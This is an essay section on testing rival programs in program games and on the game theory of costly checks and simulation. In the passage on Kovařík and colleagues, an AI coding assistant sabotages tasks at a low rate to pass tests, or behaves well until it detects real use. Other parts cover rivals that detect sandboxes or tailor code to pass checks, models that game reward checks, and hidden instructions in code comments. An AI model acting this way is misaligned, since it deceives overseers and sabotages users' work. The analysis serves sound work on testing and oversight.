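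Differences between a test and a match can also cause honest mistakes. One 2013 entry replaced Scheme's `eval` function with its own version when simulating opponents. The replacement didn't accept all the usual arguments, so the entry crashed whenever an opponent used `eval` in the ordinary way.

A rival's surroundings are hardest to control when a program runs it during play. The nested run starts deeper in the call stack and has less time left than the real one. The organiser can hide much of this difference by supplying a function that starts every nested program in a new process with its own clock. The sandbox should also look the same in nested and real runs, because a rival could cooperate whenever it detects that the network is switched off.

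A simpler approach is to limit what programs can observe. After the 2013 tournament, a participant proposed banning timing functions, threads and nearly all libraries, and changing the payoffs so that nobody could benefit from making an opponent hang. If programs can read only their inputs and random numbers supplied by the organiser, a deterministic rival cannot distinguish a test on the live input from the game.

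Long matches with random moves are still a problem, because the player doesn't know the live input and a rival can be written to defect only after a history that the tests are unlikely to include.

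## Deciding how much checking is worth its cost

Testing may never remove all of a player's doubt about a rival, so the player has to decide when to stop. Another check is worth making if it is likely to improve the player's decision enough to justify the resources it uses.

### What each check costs

| Check | Model tokens | Processor time and delay | Set-up work | Exposure to hostile code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
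| Reading | Hundreds or thousands per program | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | Comments and strings may contain instructions aimed at the model |
| One run on the live input | None | Usually under a second, plus sandbox start-up | A sandbox that matches the game | The rival's code runs once |
| Fuzzing | None, or a few to write the generator | Seconds to hours | The sandbox, an input generator and a property to test | The rival's code runs thousands or millions of times |
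| Symbolic execution | None for a solver, many if a model helps | Seconds to days | Set-up code, and sometimes a translation or a rewritten loop | None if the tool only analyses the code, otherwise the same as running it |

The number of tokens depends on how the player uses the model. In tests by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 needed about a quarter as many tokens to judge a trace as to judge source code. Gordian saves tokens by calling a model only for the difficult calculations.

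Set-up is mostly a one-off cost. A sandbox built for the first rival in a tournament also works for the twentieth.

Delay can be harmful if the game continues during the check. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four AI agents need a shared password to escape. An agent can pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent who proposes a wrong password dies, but if nobody proposes a password in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

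### A trust decision

Suppose a player can trust a rival or walk away. Trust earns 2 points if the rival honours it and loses 5 if the rival betrays it. Walking away earns 0. If 80% of rivals are trustworthy, trusting all of them earns an average of

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6.

Now suppose the player reads each program first and trusts only the rivals that look trustworthy. The best model in SPARC scored 88.0% on masked code. A reader who is right 88% of the time about both kinds of rival would approve 88% of the trustworthy ones and 12% of the others, which earns

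0.8 × 0.88 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.12 × 5 = 1.288.

With a perfect check, the player would trust every trustworthy rival and no others, earning 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points per rival before deducting anything for the check. Running the code after reading it can therefore add at most 1.6 − 1.288 = 0.312 points per rival. If setting up the sandbox is equivalent to losing 5 points, the player needs at least 17 rivals to make up the loss, even if nothing is deducted for the runs.

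Running every program gains an average of 0.312 points per rival, mostly from rivals that the reader rejected. The reader approves 72.8% of all rivals, and about 97% of those are trustworthy, so a run rarely changes the decision and adds about 0.16 points per approved rival. Among the rejected rivals, 35% are actually trustworthy, and a run adds about 0.71 points per rejected rival. If each run deducts 0.3 points, the average net gain across all rivals is only 0.012 points when every program is run, but 0.11 when only the rejected ones are.

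When running the rival's program is perfectly reliable and uses fewer resources than asking a model for a verdict, the player can skip the verdict. A quick look at the code still helps the player set up the run correctly.

### An order of checks and when to stop

| What the player needs | Checks, in order | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The move on a known live input | Read for randomness, clock calls and nested runs, then run the rival on the exact input | After one completed run if the rival is deterministic, or once repeated runs clearly favour one decision |
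| Moves on unknown future inputs | Read for triggers, run the match the player plans to play, then run every history if there are few enough. Otherwise solve for suspicious branches and fuzz the rest | When the tests cover every history, a bad result changes the plan, or more tests would cost more than they could save |
| A guarantee for every input | Fuzz briefly for a counterexample, try to solve for one, then attempt a proof | At a counterexample, a complete proof or the end of a fixed budget |

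When a rival makes random choices, the player can often decide without estimating its behaviour precisely. In the trust decision above, trusting is the better choice if the rival honours trust more than 5/7 of the time (about 71%). A rival that honoured trust exactly 5/7 of the time would do so in nine runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Nine runs without a betrayal are therefore reasonable evidence for trusting the rival, although estimating its betrayal rate to within 5 percentage points could take 385 runs.

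The 3/*n* bound gives a similar stopping rule for unknown inputs. After 1,000 clean random tests, the betrayal rate is probably below 0.3%. If a betrayal loses the player 5 points, further testing can save at most about 0.015 points per match, and the player should stop when testing would lose more than that. Random tests can still miss a deliberately hidden trigger, so the player should solve for inputs that satisfy suspicious conditions before doing much fuzzing.

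When the player needs a guarantee, it makes sense to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because the search usually takes less work and finding a counterexample makes the proof unnecessary. If the budget runs out before the player finds either, the answer is "don't know", and the player can submit a program that doesn't depend on the guarantee, such as tit for tat.

### When rivals adapt to the check

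The value of 0.312 assumes that rivals don't respond to the check. SPARC's programs came from a library whose contributors weren't trying to fool anyone, but a rival who knows how the player checks can look for a program that passes.

Suppose the 20% of rivals who betray trust all find programs that the reader approves. The reader still approves 88% of the trustworthy rivals, so following its advice earns

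0.8 × 0.88 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.408.

That is less than the 0.6 from trusting everyone, even though the reader still judges 70% of all rivals correctly. The player should now ignore the reader, and a perfect check is worth one point more than trusting everyone. More rivals may also start to betray once they see that it works.

Language models already write programs that respond to an opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o classify these responses. Models told to use deception tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they used feints with any frequency. Models told to cooperate mostly wrote defences. These programs targeted the opponent's strategy, but the same skills could be used to target its method of checking.

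Training can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. Le and colleagues trained two small coding models using different security checks as the reward. The models learned to satisfy whichever check they trained on, but those rewarded for passing FALCON's trace-based check did better on hidden tests than those rewarded by a static analyser or a learned scoring model.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works out how a strategic program would respond to a known number of tests. In its example, a company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never sabotages a test, uses it for 10,000 tasks. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is a saboteur. If saboteurs always sabotage 1% of tasks, a clean record reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

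A strategic saboteur would choose a lower rate, ideally about 1 in 1,000 if it can't tell tests from real tasks and gains nothing from honest work. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it sabotages ten real tasks on average. The tests catch most such saboteurs and limit the damage from the rest, but a clean record is much weaker evidence than it was against the fixed 1% rate.

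Fewer tests are enough if honest work is also rewarded. Let *u* be the payoff from an honest task divided by the payoff from a sabotaged one. Their formula implies that *n* tests remove the incentive to sabotage when *u* is at least 1/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 tests, the payoff from an honest task needs to be only about a thousandth of the payoff from a sabotaged one.

This deterrent fails when a program can detect real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. Kovařík and colleagues show that even occasional clues can be enough. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, a saboteur's best plan may be to behave well until it sees one. It would then pass every test, however many were run.

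### Simulation games

A perfect check can change rivals' behaviour in the checking player's favour. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can learn the other's move at a cost *c* and then make the best reply. The other player can't tell whether the first has done so.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. The table shows Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars:

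| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't check the AI, she walks out, because Bobble would earn more by defecting if she trusted it. Suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save the $7,000 by trusting Bobble without checking, which would tempt it to defect again.

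In the resulting equilibrium, both players randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. If Alice trusts blindly, she expects 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*. If she checks, she avoids the loss but pays *c*, so she expects 25(1 − *d*) − *c*. These are equal when *d* = *c*/100, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly, so defecting earns Bobble 150 × 1/6 = 25, the same as cooperating. Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble earns $25,000.

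The cost of the check affects Bobble's behaviour more than Alice's:

| Cost of a check | Alice checks | Bobble defects | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 of the time | 1% of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 of the time | 7% of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 of the time | 15% of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | Often enough to keep Alice away | 0 | 0 |

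Alice doesn't need to check more often when the cost of a check, *c*, falls. Her checking rate only has to keep Bobble indifferent, and *c* doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Similarly, in other simulation games, the checking player can keep the same strategy between certain threshold values of *c*, while the other player's strategy changes linearly with *c*. Whenever the checking player checks only some of the time, the information from a check is worth exactly *c*.

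In the earlier trust decision, where betrayal costs 5 points, similar reasoning gives a betrayal rate of *c*/5 if rivals are tempted to betray and respond in this way. With a perfect check that costs 0.1 points, 2% of rivals would betray, instead of the fixed 20%.

The equilibrium in which Alice walks out also exists at any positive checking cost. If she expects Bobble to defect almost every time, checking isn't worth its cost, and Bobble has no reason to change. A low checking cost therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

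Alice could do better by committing to a checking rate in advance. If she checked slightly more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always cooperate and she would earn about $19,200. But once Bobble always cooperates, she would rather skip the check, so Bobble has little reason to believe her promise. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers the same problem for clients who inspect AI-generated work and looks for contracts that make a declared inspection rate believable. In a program game, a player can write the rate into the submitted code, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

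The 2023 paper also proves a general result for "generalised trust games", in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second player could commit to a move that the first could see. Except in some games with ties, checking always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if its cost is low enough.

### Checks that don't help, or do harm

The result depends on learning the rival's actual move. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a check that reveals only how often a randomising program cooperates. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000.

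If Alice paid for the check, she would then trust any robot that cooperates at least 5/6 of the time, because the cost of the check would already be spent. Bob could therefore submit a robot that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, which would reduce her expected profit from trust to zero. She couldn't recover the cost of the check, so she doesn't buy it and walks out as before.

The check becomes useful again if Alice can risk less. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only when the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to have the robot cooperate that often, and Alice's profit can cover a cheap check. A player who faces a random rival should therefore look for a way to start with smaller stakes.

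Bob may also influence what the check costs. He can obfuscate his program to make checking harder. Or, to win Alice's trust, he can simplify it and even help pay for the check. But if he pays, she may check carelessly and keep some of the money.

In some games, the option to check harms one of the players. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, the player who is checked can't benefit. The checking player can lose too, as in this game from the 2023 paper, where the row player can check and the row player's payoff comes first:

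| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player always earns more by choosing left, so without a check the column player chooses left and the row player replies with down, earning 2 while the column player earns 1. If the row player is certain to check, the column player can choose right instead. The row player's best reply is then up, which earns the row player 1 and the column player 2. A free, voluntary check adds this second outcome as an equilibrium, and it leaves the row player worse off. If someone pays the row player to check, the equilibrium that is better for the row player disappears.

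A check can also harm both players by exposing a secret. For example, suppose two people can start a business that earns each 100, and one keeps the profit in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the other partner has no reason to guess. But if simulation is easy, that partner can use it to learn the password. The owner expects the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither partner earns anything.

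Sometimes both players do best when checking has an intermediate cost. Kovařík and colleagues combine the business with an unfair guessing game, and let Bob choose which of the two to play with Alice. If checks are free, both get nothing because Alice would steal the password. If checks cost too much, both get nothing because Bob would choose the unfair game. At a cost of 101, checking is worthwhile for Alice to avoid losing the unfair game, but not to steal the password, which would gain her only 100. In an equilibrium at this cost, Alice checks a quarter of the time, Bob almost always chooses the business, and they earn about 100 and 75 respectively.

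### Why a check alone doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a player in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma can pay to learn a move that the rival has already fixed. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so the information is worth nothing. The rival has no reason to cooperate, because the player will defect anyway. Alice's situation was different because her best reply depended on what she learned.

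In a program game, the rival's move isn't fixed in this way, because a player's choice of program can affect it, as Duclaux and colleagues explain. If a player submits a program that copies the rival's simulated move, such as `mirror`, the rival has a reason to cooperate. Copying a cooperator earns the player less than defecting would, but the submitted program can't switch to defecting after the simulation.

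*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for two AI agents that watch a simulation of their own match before they play. With a single simulation, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome, because an agent that has seen the simulation knows it is in the real match, where its move can no longer influence the other agent.

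Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on, with a small chance of stopping at each level. If that chance is 1%, there are 99 simulated matches on average for each real one. An agent can't tell whether its match is simulated or real, and defecting in a simulation would make the agents watching it less likely to cooperate. Both agents can therefore cooperate in equilibrium, for example if each defects only after seeing the other defect. However, one agent could also threaten to defect unless it gets an unfair deal, such as being allowed to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.
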